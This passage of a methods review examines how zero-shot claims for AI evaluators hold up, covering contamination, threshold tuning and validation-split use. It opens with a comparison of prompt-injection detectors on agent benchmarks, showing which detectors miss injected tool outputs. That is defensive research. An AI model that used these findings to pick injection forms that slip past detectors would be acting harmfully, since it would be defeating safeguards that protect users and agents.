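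Liu needed tool outputs with reliable labels, so he replayed the benchmarks' correct sequences of tool calls without using a language model. The first replay had no attacks in the data, so every output was benign. He then replayed the same calls with attacks and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

For each detector and benchmark, Liu set the decision threshold so that 1% of benign inputs caused false alarms, then measured the share of injections caught. He set the threshold using the test set's own benign inputs, which somewhat favors the detectors. The table shows six of the detectors.

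| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, with 53 of the 105 pairs of detectors in the same order on both benchmarks and 52 in opposite orders. Leaving out PIGuard raises the correlation only to 0.12. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was just 0.28. False-alarm rates at the detectors' default thresholds were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

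Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which contain 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks in BIPIA's test half turned up, and the 95.1% comes from those attacks alone. Including the training-half attacks raised the figure only to 97.9%. PIGuard had learned to detect attacks from the training half in BIPIA's kinds of document, and this carried over to the test half. Training on some of the emails may also have helped. The 95.1% is an ordinary in-domain score, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a general ability to detect injections.

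PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 attacks from InjecAgent, another collection, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks it had not. Training on an attack's text therefore gave no visible advantage when the rest of the input was unfamiliar. However, the 55.8% figure is based on only nine attacks. If some attacks are much harder to detect than others, the comparison could have missed a real advantage of ten points or more.

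Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu searched its agent-related training sources and found no text from any of the three benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, which resemble the inputs in the agent benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. This fits the results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but it doesn't explain every result in the table. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the injections in AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 and Prismor caught about 70% without any stated training on such inputs. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks happen to resemble the direct prompts in Prismor's training data, so the form of the attack seems to matter as well as the form of the surrounding text. The detectors also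 differ in size, age and design, and Liu could search the training data of only two of them.

For PIGuard at least, the form of the training input mattered more than strings shared with the test data, and a text search alone would have been misleading. It would have flagged most of the InjecAgent attacks as contaminated, although PIGuard had no visible advantage on them. It would not have flagged the attacks in BIPIA's test half, where PIGuard did far better than on any other benchmark. An audit should therefore also establish where the training data came from and what a typical training input looked like.

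### Evaluators with undisclosed training data

For the other thirteen detectors, Liu had to rely on their developers' descriptions. Wolf Defender's developers report results on a test set made from AgentDojo's attacks but haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't confirm whether the detector's 73.8% on AgentDojo is a zero-shot result. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) has the same difficulty with a model that scores text against written criteria. It acknowledges that contamination can't be ruled out and looks for indirect signs of it.

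Publishing the fine-tuning data solves only part of the problem, because most evaluators start from a language model whose original training data are secret. Only the developers of such a model can search those data for test questions. According to *MMBench-Live* (2026), the developers of Llama 2 found that more than 16% of MMLU's questions were contaminated. Calling a prompted judge "zero-shot" on a public dataset usually means only that nobody is known to have trained it on that dataset.

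One way to look for signs of memorization without the training data is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that some commercial models could do this, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen them, since it may remember only the right answer. The same paper cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across kinds of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

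Test makers can also choose data that developers are unlikely to have trained on. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on the validation splits of two existing preference datasets, on the grounds that developers usually leave such splits out of training. This lowers the risk of overlap, but some developers may still train on them.

### Test data newer than the model

If a model's training data end before anyone wrote the test items, the model can't have memorized them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose makers keep collecting new problems from three programming sites and record when each one appeared. Testers can then use only the problems published after a model's training cutoff.

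Besides testing the detectors, Liu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether a tool output contained an injection. It caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. Memory of the benchmark can't explain that result, because the model's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo was released.

The date to compare with a model's training cutoff is when the test items first appeared, which may be long before the benchmark's release. RewardBench came out in March 2024, after Llama 3.1's stated cutoff, but its developers suspect that Llama 3.1 had trained on some of the benchmark's prompts, which were older than the benchmark itself. The cutoff also has to cover every stage of training. A judge built on a 2023 model but fine-tuned on conversations from 2025 may have seen anything published before the later date.

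A benchmark's release date can also rule out overlap only for models trained before that date. JudgeBench was new to every model in 2024, but a judge based on a 2026 model could have been trained on all of it. Some benchmarks are therefore released in dated editions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduced one of these, ArxivRollBench, which has 2025 and 2026 editions. Each edition has different questions, so scores may differ between editions because the difficulty changed, and a fair comparison requires running every evaluator on the same edition.

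The paper also distinguishes contamination by test items from overtraining on the type of task, and a date check addresses only the first. If BIPIA's developers wrote new attacks and placed them in the same kinds of emails and tables, every attack would be newer than PIGuard. PIGuard would probably still catch most of them, as it did with the test half, but its score would predict its performance on AgentDojo no better than its score on the test half does.

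## Whether tuning a threshold breaks the zero-shot claim

Most verifiers output a score and label a claim "supported" if the score is above a threshold. Developers who choose that threshold using labelled claims from the test dataset have tuned the verifier on that dataset, even if they never trained the model on it.

Suppose a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts 95% of the supported claims in a dataset and rejects 50% of the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%. The developer tries other thresholds on labelled claims from the same dataset and settles on 0.8. The verifier now accepts 85% of the supported claims and rejects 75% of the unsupported ones, which raises its balanced accuracy to 80%. The model and its ROC AUC haven't changed. The extra 7.5 points come from using labels to fit the threshold to this dataset's scores.

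A zero-shot test at the dataset level rules out tuning on the dataset, so only the 72.5% counts as zero-shot. The 80% still estimates how well the verifier would do for a user who has labelled data of the same kind, provided the developer chose the threshold on a validation split and measured the result on a test split. If the developer used the same claims for both steps, the score is also partly luck.

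Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured how much choosing a single threshold on the test claims can inflate accuracy. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification. Their system sends each claim to Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability instead of text, and passes it on to the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra if Jev's confidence is below a threshold. Jev alone had a balanced accuracy of 73.3% on 495 claims. The combined system reached 75.8% when they chose the threshold on those same claims. It reached 74.1% when they chose the threshold on four fifths of the claims and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappeared.

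The best threshold was also unstable. In 1,000 repetitions with different subsets, the procedure picked 0.80 in 669 cases and the highest available value in 253. A threshold of 0.80 sends 17% of claims to GPT-6 Astra, while the highest value sends 65%.

### A verifier meant to work without tuning

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that originally combined ten fact-checking datasets. The MiniCheck-FT5 model trained on 35,000 examples, 21,000 from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic, with none from the benchmark. Many earlier studies had tuned a threshold for each dataset. *MiniCheck* instead set it at the midpoint of each verifier's score range,

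t = (v_min + v_max) / 2

which is 0.5 for most verifiers. The rule needs no labels, so a developer can apply the verifier to a new task straight away. With this threshold MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4 and clearly beat AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker.

An appendix repeats the comparison with thresholds tuned on each dataset's validation split. The table shows average balanced accuracy on the test splits.

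| Verifier | Midpoint threshold | Tuned for each dataset | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 0.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% | 2.5 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 69.4% | 2.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 71.3% | 9.2 |

The paper describes the results with and without tuning as qualitatively similar. The same system wins both times, but tuning cuts its lead over AlignScore from 4.3 points to 2.9 and moves SummaC-CV from last place in the table to third. (The paper prints the same figure for SummaC-CV's average and its score on one dataset, probably by mistake, but its scores on the other nine datasets rise by about as much.) On FactCheck-GPT, one of the ten datasets, SummaC-CV rose from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 74.3%. Its scores had already separated supported from unsupported claims fairly well, but the midpoint was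 the wrong threshold.

Tuning the threshold did little to improve MiniCheck-FT5's scores. It lowered them on four of the ten datasets, because the best threshold on a validation split isn't always the best on the test split. *MiniCheck* points out that most verifiers give scores near the ends of their range, so small changes to the threshold affect few verdicts.

The measured benefit of the synthetic training data also depends on the threshold. Without the data, the model averaged 59.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 69.1% with tuned thresholds. Adding the data raised these averages by 14.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. More than half of the 14.8-point gain seems to come from scores falling on the correct side of 0.5, which a user with labels could have achieved by moving the threshold. A user without labels would benefit from the full gain.

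### FactCG's lead over GPT-4o

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, instead tuned a separate threshold for each dataset in LLM-AggreFact, which by then had an eleventh, RAGTruth. They chose each threshold to two decimal places on that dataset's validation split. Their main results use these thresholds, and an appendix gives the results at 0.5. They trained their verifier, FactCG, on MiniCheck's data plus new synthetic examples whose claims combine several linked facts.

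| Verifier | Base model | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| FactCG | DeBERTa | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck | DeBERTa | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| FactCG | Flan-T5 | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| MiniCheck | Flan-T5 | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| FactCG | RoBERTa | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| MiniCheck | RoBERTa | 73.5% | 74.4% |

GPT-4o has the same score in both columns because Lei and colleagues did not tune it. The paper's claim that FactCG outperforms GPT-4o is true only when FactCG uses labelled data from the test datasets and GPT-4o does not. At a threshold of 0.5, the best version of FactCG scores 0.3 points below GPT-4o.

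The evidence that the new training data helps is also weaker at a threshold of 0.5, where FactCG has a clear advantage over MiniCheck only with DeBERTa. With tuned thresholds, it beats MiniCheck on all three base models. Lei and colleagues argue that a single threshold may underestimate what a model can do. The Flan-T5 results fit that view, since the new data may have improved how the model ranks claims while shifting the scores so that 0.5 is a worse cutoff. But without labels to tune the threshold, someone using the Flan-T5 version would, on average, gain nothing over MiniCheck.

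### The leaderboard in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes its systems as tested zero-shot, but recommends that users explore tuning in practice. It says tuning improves results slightly and does little for frontier language models. The tuned results in *MiniCheck* cover only specialised checkers, so they can't be used to check the claim about frontier models. Among those checkers, SummaC-CV gains more than slightly from tuning.

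*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the five highest averages on 15 November 2026 were 79.5% for nimble-v4-max, 79.0% for Clef, 78.7% for both Decider v1.2 and Jev, and 78.5% for d1-ultra. All five are decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, so developers could tune a threshold for any of them. First and fifth place are only one point apart, whereas tuning added 1.6 points to FactCG's best average. A leaderboard that mixed tuned and untuned entries could therefore put the top systems in the wrong order.

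Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, a system that combines answers from three commercial models. GauntletScore averaged 79.51% on the test split. They chose its rules and thresholds on the benchmark's development split, with the same settings for all eleven datasets. The system scored 80.07% on the batches they used to build it and 79.26% on a fresh batch from the same split, so their choices inflated the development score by less than a point. The test score is a fair estimate for new claims from these eleven datasets, but it is not zero-shot at the dataset level, because they had run up to 6,206 labelled claims from the same datasets through the system. They acknowledge that the rules may suit the style of those datasets.

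The most prominent claim for GauntletScore is its lead on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, where it scores 76.5%, more than six points above the next-best leaderboard entry, FactCG at 70.1%. The FactCG score appears to be untuned, since Lei and colleagues report 70.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 73.8% with tuning. Against the tuned version, the lead is less than three points. With only 57 unsupported claims in this test set, GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 69.8% to 83.0%, so a lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

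### Alternatives to tuning on each dataset

ROC AUC doesn't require a threshold, but anyone who uses the verifier to accept or reject claims still needs one. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, Jev had an AUC of 0.868 but still accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14.1%, although its balanced accuracy was almost the same. GPT-6 Astra has no AUC to compare with Jev's because its interface returns no probabilities. AUC would also not have shown that SummaC-CV's threshold was badly placed.

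A single global threshold cannot be adjusted for each dataset, but developers may still choose it using labels from the test datasets. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint from Constellation Network, the vendor of the detector it tests, used one threshold for 16 public sets of malicious and benign prompts. Goehausen and Sousa considered only thresholds that flagged at most 1% of benign prompts overall, and chose the one with the highest F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

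The preprint gives two accounts of where the threshold came from: validation data inside each training fold in one passage, and predictions on the held-out folds, which also supply the headline results, in another. Choosing a single threshold on 12,111 samples probably adds little bias. But the detector was trained on other samples from the same 16 datasets, so its headline scores would not be zero-shot at the dataset level with any threshold.

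A single threshold can also suit some datasets much better than others. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, the detector flagged 2.7% of prompts instead of 1%. On ilion-bench, its F1 rose from 74.6% to 83.6% when Goehausen and Sousa adjusted the threshold to match a rival's false-positive rate on that dataset. They concede that choosing a threshold on the rows being scored is "double-dipping". Apart from a separate comparison with the competitor Lakera Guard, they show adjusted results only where the adjustment improves their own detector's score.

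Fixing the false-positive rate lets researchers compare detectors that raise false alarms equally often. Choosing a threshold that gives this rate requires inputs known to be benign. If these come from the test dataset, as in Liu's comparison of prompt-injection detectors at 1%, the threshold is partly tuned to that dataset. If they come from elsewhere, the detector can perform very differently on the test data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for a 1% rate on one dataset, applied them unchanged to other data, and found that detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks.

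### When users have labels

Many users can label some of their own data and tune the threshold on it, so a test with a fixed threshold may be a poor guide to the results they could get. Lei and colleagues note that commercial fact-checking services from Google and Amazon already let customers adjust the threshold. Testing SummaC-CV at a fixed threshold would have led such customers to reject it for a fault they could have corrected. A fixed threshold also can't reflect how much each kind of error matters to a particular user.

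These are good reasons to report tuned results, but a comparison is fair only if every system has access to the same labels. A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to tune, but researchers could use the labels to choose its prompt or give it worked examples. Lei and colleagues report no such adjustment for GPT-4o.

The same problem affects Hobbs and Hinson's comparison of GauntletScore with the models it combines. They used a threshold of 0.5 for one of these models, which accepted 89.1% of supported claims but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones. A higher threshold would have caught more unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones, and might have raised the model's balanced accuracy above 77.9%. Part of GauntletScore's 1.7-point lead may therefore come from tuning only GauntletScore.

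Tuning also needs enough labeled examples of both supported and unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef's sample has 45 claims from each dataset, but only four of the RAGTruth claims are unsupported. Changing the verdict on one of those four would move the dataset's balanced accuracy by 12.5 points. A user with so few labels might do better with the midpoint as the threshold.

The name of a result should specify what the developers tuned and on which data. An accurate name would be "trained without the target dataset, threshold tuned on its validation split", since "zero-shot" alone is misleading. Reporting scores both with and without threshold tuning, as *MiniCheck* and *FactCG* do, is better still because only readers with labeled data can tune a threshold themselves.

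### Prompts, rules and checkpoints

Choosing a prompt on labelled data from the target dataset is also tuning, and do Rosario and Atef chose their prompts on the same development split that supplied their 495 scored claims. Shortly before publication they noticed that Jev's instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, while GPT-6 Astra's did not. They added the missing instruction and ran GPT-6 Astra again. Without that correction, part of any difference between the models could have come from the prompts.

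Hand-written rules raise the same issue. Hobbs and Hinson adopted a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, because it had helped on development data. On the test split, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Supported claims are much more common, so these were about 0.5% of the unsupported claims and about 0.5% of the supported ones. The rule therefore made almost no difference to balanced accuracy over the pooled claims. It could affect the leaderboard average differently, because that average gives every dataset equal weight.

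Test data can also influence the design of the training set. Lei and colleagues compared synthetic claims built from simple chains of facts with claims built from branching networks, and used the chains because they worked better. The averages they report for the chains match their main test results, so the comparison used the test datasets. If this comparison guided their choice, the test datasets helped to select the training data without being part of it. The chains' advantage was at most 0.7 points, so any effect on FactCG's scores was probably small.

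Checkpoints should be chosen as carefully as thresholds. Gekhman and colleagues' choice of checkpoint may have favored test sets built from CNN/DailyMail. The T0 researchers avoided this risk by using only their training datasets to choose a checkpoint. This approach may not select the best checkpoint for a new dataset, but a user without labels would have no way to find a better one.

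## Using a validation split when there is no test split

Even an evaluator with fixed settings needs labelled data for its final score. Researchers often can't get the labels for the official test split, so many use the validation split instead. This can be sound, depending on how they and the developers of the models they test have already used that split.

### Why a test split may be unavailable

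There are several possible reasons:

- Competition organizers often keep the test labels on a server. Researchers can still get a score by submitting their evaluator's verdicts, usually a limited number of times.
- The server may have closed, in which case nobody can get a score.
- Some dataset makers never release the test labels, or even the test items.
- Others publish a dataset as one undivided set.

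*TRUE* marks six of its 11 datasets as having no open test set. One is FEVER, which was the basis of a public competition. At least three others have no separate test split because *TRUE* uses the whole dataset: all 1,600 rated summaries in SummEval (16 systems' summaries of 100 articles), all 2,500 summaries in MNBM and all 1,088 chatbot responses in Q².

Datasets without separate training, validation and test splits are common in this field. *MiniCheck* describes human-labelled datasets of real model errors as "largely test-only", since the labels are hard to collect in large numbers. *TRUE* calls all its data "development sets", but that name hardly distinguishes an undivided dataset from a test set.

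### When a validation split works as a test

The name of a split has no effect on the statistics. Suppose that nobody used the validation split V to build or adjust an evaluator f, and that V and the test split T are random samples from the same collection. Then the expected accuracy is the same on both:

E[Acc(f, V)] = E[Acc(f, T)]

Developers normally choose settings on the validation split, which makes it unsuitable for testing. When a zero-shot evaluation holds out the whole dataset, developers choose no settings on any of its splits, so the validation split can serve as the test set.

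The argument has two conditions. First, nobody may have used V to train, tune or select any part of the system, including the version reported. Second, V and T must be alike. If T contains newer articles or harder questions, a score on V is still a fair estimate of performance on items like those in V, but it doesn't predict the official test score.

### Development sets in TRUE

*TRUE* reports development-set results for all 11 datasets, including the five with an open test set. Its stated reason is that the fact-checking methods run zero-shot and ROC AUC requires no threshold. The one exception is SummaC-ZS, whose training data overlap with two of the datasets.

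An appendix gives test results for the five datasets with open test sets, so readers can check how well the substitution worked. The table shows the scores of the T5 model trained on ANLI, and how much scores changed from development to test for all eight individual methods in both sets of results.

| Dataset | ANLI model, development | ANLI model, test | Average change, eight methods | Largest change |
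|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 89.4 | 89.2 | +0.4 | −2.5 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.8 | −1.3 | −4.2 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 75.9 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 87.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| VitaminC | 88.3 | 89.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |

Across all 40 comparisons, test scores averaged less than 0.1 points below development scores, so the development scores show no sign of general inflation. Individual scores typically differed by about 1.2 points between splits, in either direction. For each dataset, the best individual method was the same on both splits.

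The second condition holds only approximately. All eight methods scored higher on VitaminC's test split, and seven of eight scored lower on DialFact's. VitaminC's development set has 63,054 examples, so its shifts of one or two points are unlikely to be due to chance. Its test split is probably a little easier. A shift that affects every method in the same direction has little effect on comparisons between them, but it matters when comparing a development score with another paper's test score.

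This check covers only the datasets where *TRUE* could have used a test split. It excludes FEVER, which has no open test set, and any undivided dataset, which has no second sample.

### How much selection can inflate a score

*TRUE* didn't tune thresholds for its main results, but it made a few choices after seeing scores. It reports the precision version of BERTScore, a text-similarity method, because that version did better in preliminary experiments. For the same reason, its main results include SummaC-ZS instead of the related SummaC-Conv. Choices like these slightly break the first condition, and the size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and the number of test items.

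Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints of a verifier, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and scores them on 500 validation items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.75 · 0.25 / 500) = 0.019

or 1.9 points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest of them is expected to be about 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best checkpoint will therefore appear to be about 78% accurate, three points too high, although it is no better than the others.

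More generally, the expected inflation for k equally good candidates is about

c_k · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of items, and c_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table gives the inflation in percentage points at a true accuracy of 75%.

| Validation items | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
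|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 19,972 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first row uses the size of QAGS-XSum, the second-smallest dataset in *TRUE*, and the last uses the size of a FEVER development set. An amount of selection that would be harmless on FEVER could decide which system scores highest on QAGS-XSum.

The real inflation is usually smaller, for two reasons. First, checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the three points in the example become 1.3. Second, the candidates may differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead will carry over to new data.

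After comparing the methods, *TRUE* averaged the scores of the three best into an ensemble, a choice that carried over to the test sets. Across FRANK, BEGIN, DialFact and PAWS, the ensemble beat the best individual method by 3.9 points on the development sets and 3.3 points on the test sets. The 0.6-point drop is consistent with a small selection effect, but it could also be chance.

### Keeping choices off the validation split

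Strong, Aly and Vlachos took more care to avoid selection in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024). Their system, Zero-NatVer, prompts Llama3-8B to break a claim into small pieces, match each piece to the evidence, and decide how they are logically related. Fixed rules then turn these relations into a verdict. To identify each relation, the system asks ten differently worded yes-or-no questions and averages the answers.

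Scores depend heavily on how the questions are worded. When Strong and colleagues used one randomly chosen question per relation, macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over 20 runs. The best of ten such runs would be expected to score about 5.4 points above average, partly through luck and partly because some questions are better. Some smaller sets of questions did beat the average for sets of ten. Strong and colleagues noted that selecting questions on a validation set would probably improve the system, but they chose not to because it would no longer be zero-shot.

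The format of the system's responses was checked on 100 claims from a separate dataset, and the cutoff for accepting a relation was fixed at 0.5. Other researchers therefore have good reason to accept the system's scores on development splits as test scores.

Zero-NatVer still used the evaluation data in one step. It gives more weight to questions that the language model answers confidently, and Strong and colleagues calculated these weights from the entire dataset. The calculation used no labels, so this is much less serious than choosing questions by their accuracy, but a user checking a single new claim couldn't calculate the weights in the same way. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.45 points on average across the four English datasets, so the results depend little on them.

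### A development split for every dataset

For all 11 of their fact-checking datasets, Pan and colleagues trained on the original training split and evaluated on the original development split, because many of the original datasets don't release a test set. Their table of datasets lists the evaluation data under the heading "Test".

Pan and colleagues seem to have used the development split even where a test set was available. *TRUE* lists VitaminC as having an open test set, but they evaluated on 63,054 examples, exactly the size of *TRUE*'s development set. Using the development split for every dataset is convenient, and it does no harm when the verifier was trained on another dataset, as long as nobody used that split to choose the verifier.

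Using the development split for the final score is riskier for verifiers trained on the target dataset. It is cleaner to choose their checkpoints on a held-out part of the training split, because choosing them on the development split would inflate the in-domain score and make the loss from transfer look too large.

The development splits of FEVER and VitaminC are so large that any such inflation would be tiny compared with losses of about 24 points. SciFact has only 321 evaluation examples. On these, the verifier trained on FEVER beat the one trained on SciFact by 1.9 points, which is less than one standard error of a single accuracy score on that many items.

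### Dividing a dataset that has no splits

A researcher with an undivided dataset can score an evaluator on all of it or divide it first. Climate-FEVER, a set of 1,535 claims about climate change, has been used both ways. Strong and colleagues did no training, so they could evaluate on every claim except 154 with conflicting evidence, which left 1,381. Pan and colleagues needed training data, so in their version with one combined evidence text per claim, the same total is split into 1,103 claims for training and 278 for evaluation. At 50% accuracy, the smaller evaluation set raises the standard error from 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

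Pan and colleagues made a second version of Climate-FEVER in which each claim appears five times, with a different evidence sentence each time. The 7,675 pairs are split 80/20 into training and evaluation data. If the pairs were split at random, many claims appear in both parts, which would favor the in-domain verifier but not affect one trained on another dataset.

*MiniCheck* avoided this problem in LLM-AggreFact by keeping responses to the same query in the same half. It divided only the four datasets below, because the other six already had both splits.

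| Dataset | Validation claims | Test claims | Unsupported, validation | Unsupported, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 1,656 | 1,710 | 77% | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,537 | 1,566 | 83% | 76% |
| ExpertQA | 3,773 | 3,702 | 22% | 20% |
| LFQA | 2,029 | 1,911 | 43% | 41% |

Keeping all claims about a query in the same half can make the halves less alike, because those claims tend to have the same label. On FactCheck-GPT, the share of unsupported claims differs by seven points between the halves. This difference would affect plain accuracy much more than balanced accuracy, the measure that *MiniCheck* uses.

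*MiniCheck* did not tune thresholds for its main results, so it could have scored its verifiers on both halves and got more precise results from about twice as many claims. But a benchmark also has to serve later researchers, and some of them, including the developers of FactCG and GauntletScore, have since tuned on the validation data and needed separate test data for their final scores.

### Public labels and other people's choices

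Researchers can control how they use a validation split, but not whether the developers of the underlying model trained on it, because anyone can train on public labels. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens probably included some of their datasets. Using a public test split instead carries the same risk.

*Probing Preference Representations* treats validation splits as a partial protection against it. The paper introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that measures how much a reward model's internal representation reveals about six qualities of a response. The procedure has four steps:

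1. Take labelled responses from PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and from HelpSteer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
2. Keep the reward model's parameters fixed, and train a small classifier for each quality on 9,829 to 14,735 responses.
3. Choose one of three learning rates for the classifier, using 1,000 randomly selected examples as a validation set.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 or 1,038 responses from the original validation splits.

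The original validation split is now used as the test split, and a new sample is used for validation, so the learning rate is not chosen on the data used for the final score. However, each classifier trains on other examples from the same dataset as its test items, so the test is not zero-shot at the dataset level.

The paper assumes that developers leave validation splits out of training. Even if they do, they usually use those splits for model selection. A developer who trained a reward model on HelpSteer may well have picked the checkpoint that did best on HelpSteer's validation split, and MRMBench would then test the model on items used to select it. The paper also excludes reward models known to have trained on similar data. This is a better safeguard because it addresses both training and selection, but it works only when developers disclose their training data.

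Using a split for a new purpose can also make it less informative. MRMBench merges HelpSteer's five complexity ratings into "basic" and "expert", and 87% of the training examples are basic. Five of the reward models have the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9%, which would happen if their classifiers labeled every response basic.

### Scores from different splits in one column

Strong and colleagues' English results come from HoVer's development split of 4,000 claims, 987 claims from PubHealth's test split, nearly all of Climate-FEVER, and 300 SciFact claims, which they call a test set. Averaging the results across these datasets is reasonable when every system runs on the same items, as Zero-NatVer and its main rivals did.

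Strong and colleagues' tables also include scores taken from other papers, and these are harder to compare. For RU22Fact, a set of claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine, the table gives a macro-F1 of 60.6 for a model trained on the dataset, 79.9 for Zero-NatVer and 84.4 for simply asking Llama3-8B for a verdict. The trained model's score probably comes from a harder task, so the gap is not good evidence that training on the dataset makes a verifier worse. Strong and colleagues evaluated only the 581 Russian and Ukrainian claims in the development split, which have two labels, whereas the full dataset has four languages and three labels.

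PubHealth is a less obvious case. Zero-NatVer scores 69.2 on it, and a verifier from Pan and colleagues' study scores 60.1. Pan and colleagues followed their rule and evaluated on the development split, and their score may include a third label that Strong and colleagues dropped. Each evaluation used roughly a thousand claims, so chance differences between the splits are unlikely to explain a nine-point gap, but a difference in labels might explain some of it.

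Papers can use the same name for different data. The FEVER development set has 18,209 examples in *TRUE*, which uses a version prepared for natural language inference, and 19,972 in Pan and colleagues' study.

### Stating which split a score comes from

Quang, Quang and colleagues (2026) state an unusually clear rule for choosing splits in *ALRA*, a paper that is not about evaluators. They trained small language models to imitate the next-word probabilities of a larger one, and tested them zero-shot on nine benchmarks. Their rule was to use the official test split if its labels were public and usable, and the public validation split otherwise. They therefore used the test split for five benchmarks and the validation split for the other four, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and SocialIQA.

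If the final score comes from a validation split, researchers need other data for making choices about the method. For HellaSwag and PIQA, Quang and colleagues ran side experiments comparing versions of their method on examples from the training splits. For ARC-Easy, which had a usable test split, they ran these experiments on the official validation split. They always reported the score of the last checkpoint instead of the best one, so checkpoint selection could not inflate the scores.

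The side experiments still used three of the nine benchmarks. If those experiments guided the method's design, evaluation on those three is not fully zero-shot at the dataset level, even though the scored items were new.

Quang and colleagues' headline average mixes test and validation splits, but they list which is which, so a reader can separate them. With the smaller of the two models, ALRA leads its strongest rival by an average of 1.5 points on the five test splits and 0.2 on the four validation splits. With the larger model, the leads are 1.2 and 0.4 points. The lead is therefore not due to the validation splits. With the smaller model, most of the lead comes from one benchmark, LAMBADA, where ALRA is 6.9 points ahead.

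A paper on a verifier or judge could give readers the same opportunity by stating, for each dataset:

- which version and split supplied the score, who made the split, and how many items remained after filtering
- whether the labels are public, and whether the underlying model might have trained on them
- which choices used the split's labels or unlabelled items, and what data informed the other choices
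- whether scores copied from other papers come from the same items and labels
- how many checkpoints, prompts or versions the researchers compared on the split, so that readers can estimate how much of the score is luck

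## Hidden test sets, reserves and repeated use

Anyone can train a verifier on a public validation split, or score a hundred versions on it and report the best. Organizers can prevent such training and limit repeated scoring by keeping a test set private, because developers then don't have the labels and get a score only when the organizers compute one.

How much a hidden test set protects an evaluation depends on what is kept secret. In a typical contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, the test inputs are public and only the labels are hidden, so a team could still label the inputs by hand or with a stronger model. Other organizers hide the inputs too. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a "blind" set of 180 items for a translation benchmark covering two languages of Namibia and Angola, but will publish both the items and their reference translations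 and ask developers not to look at them while building a system. The items will be new to every system at launch, but after that only developers' compliance will prevent training on them or repeated scoring.

### Why repeated scoring wears out a test set

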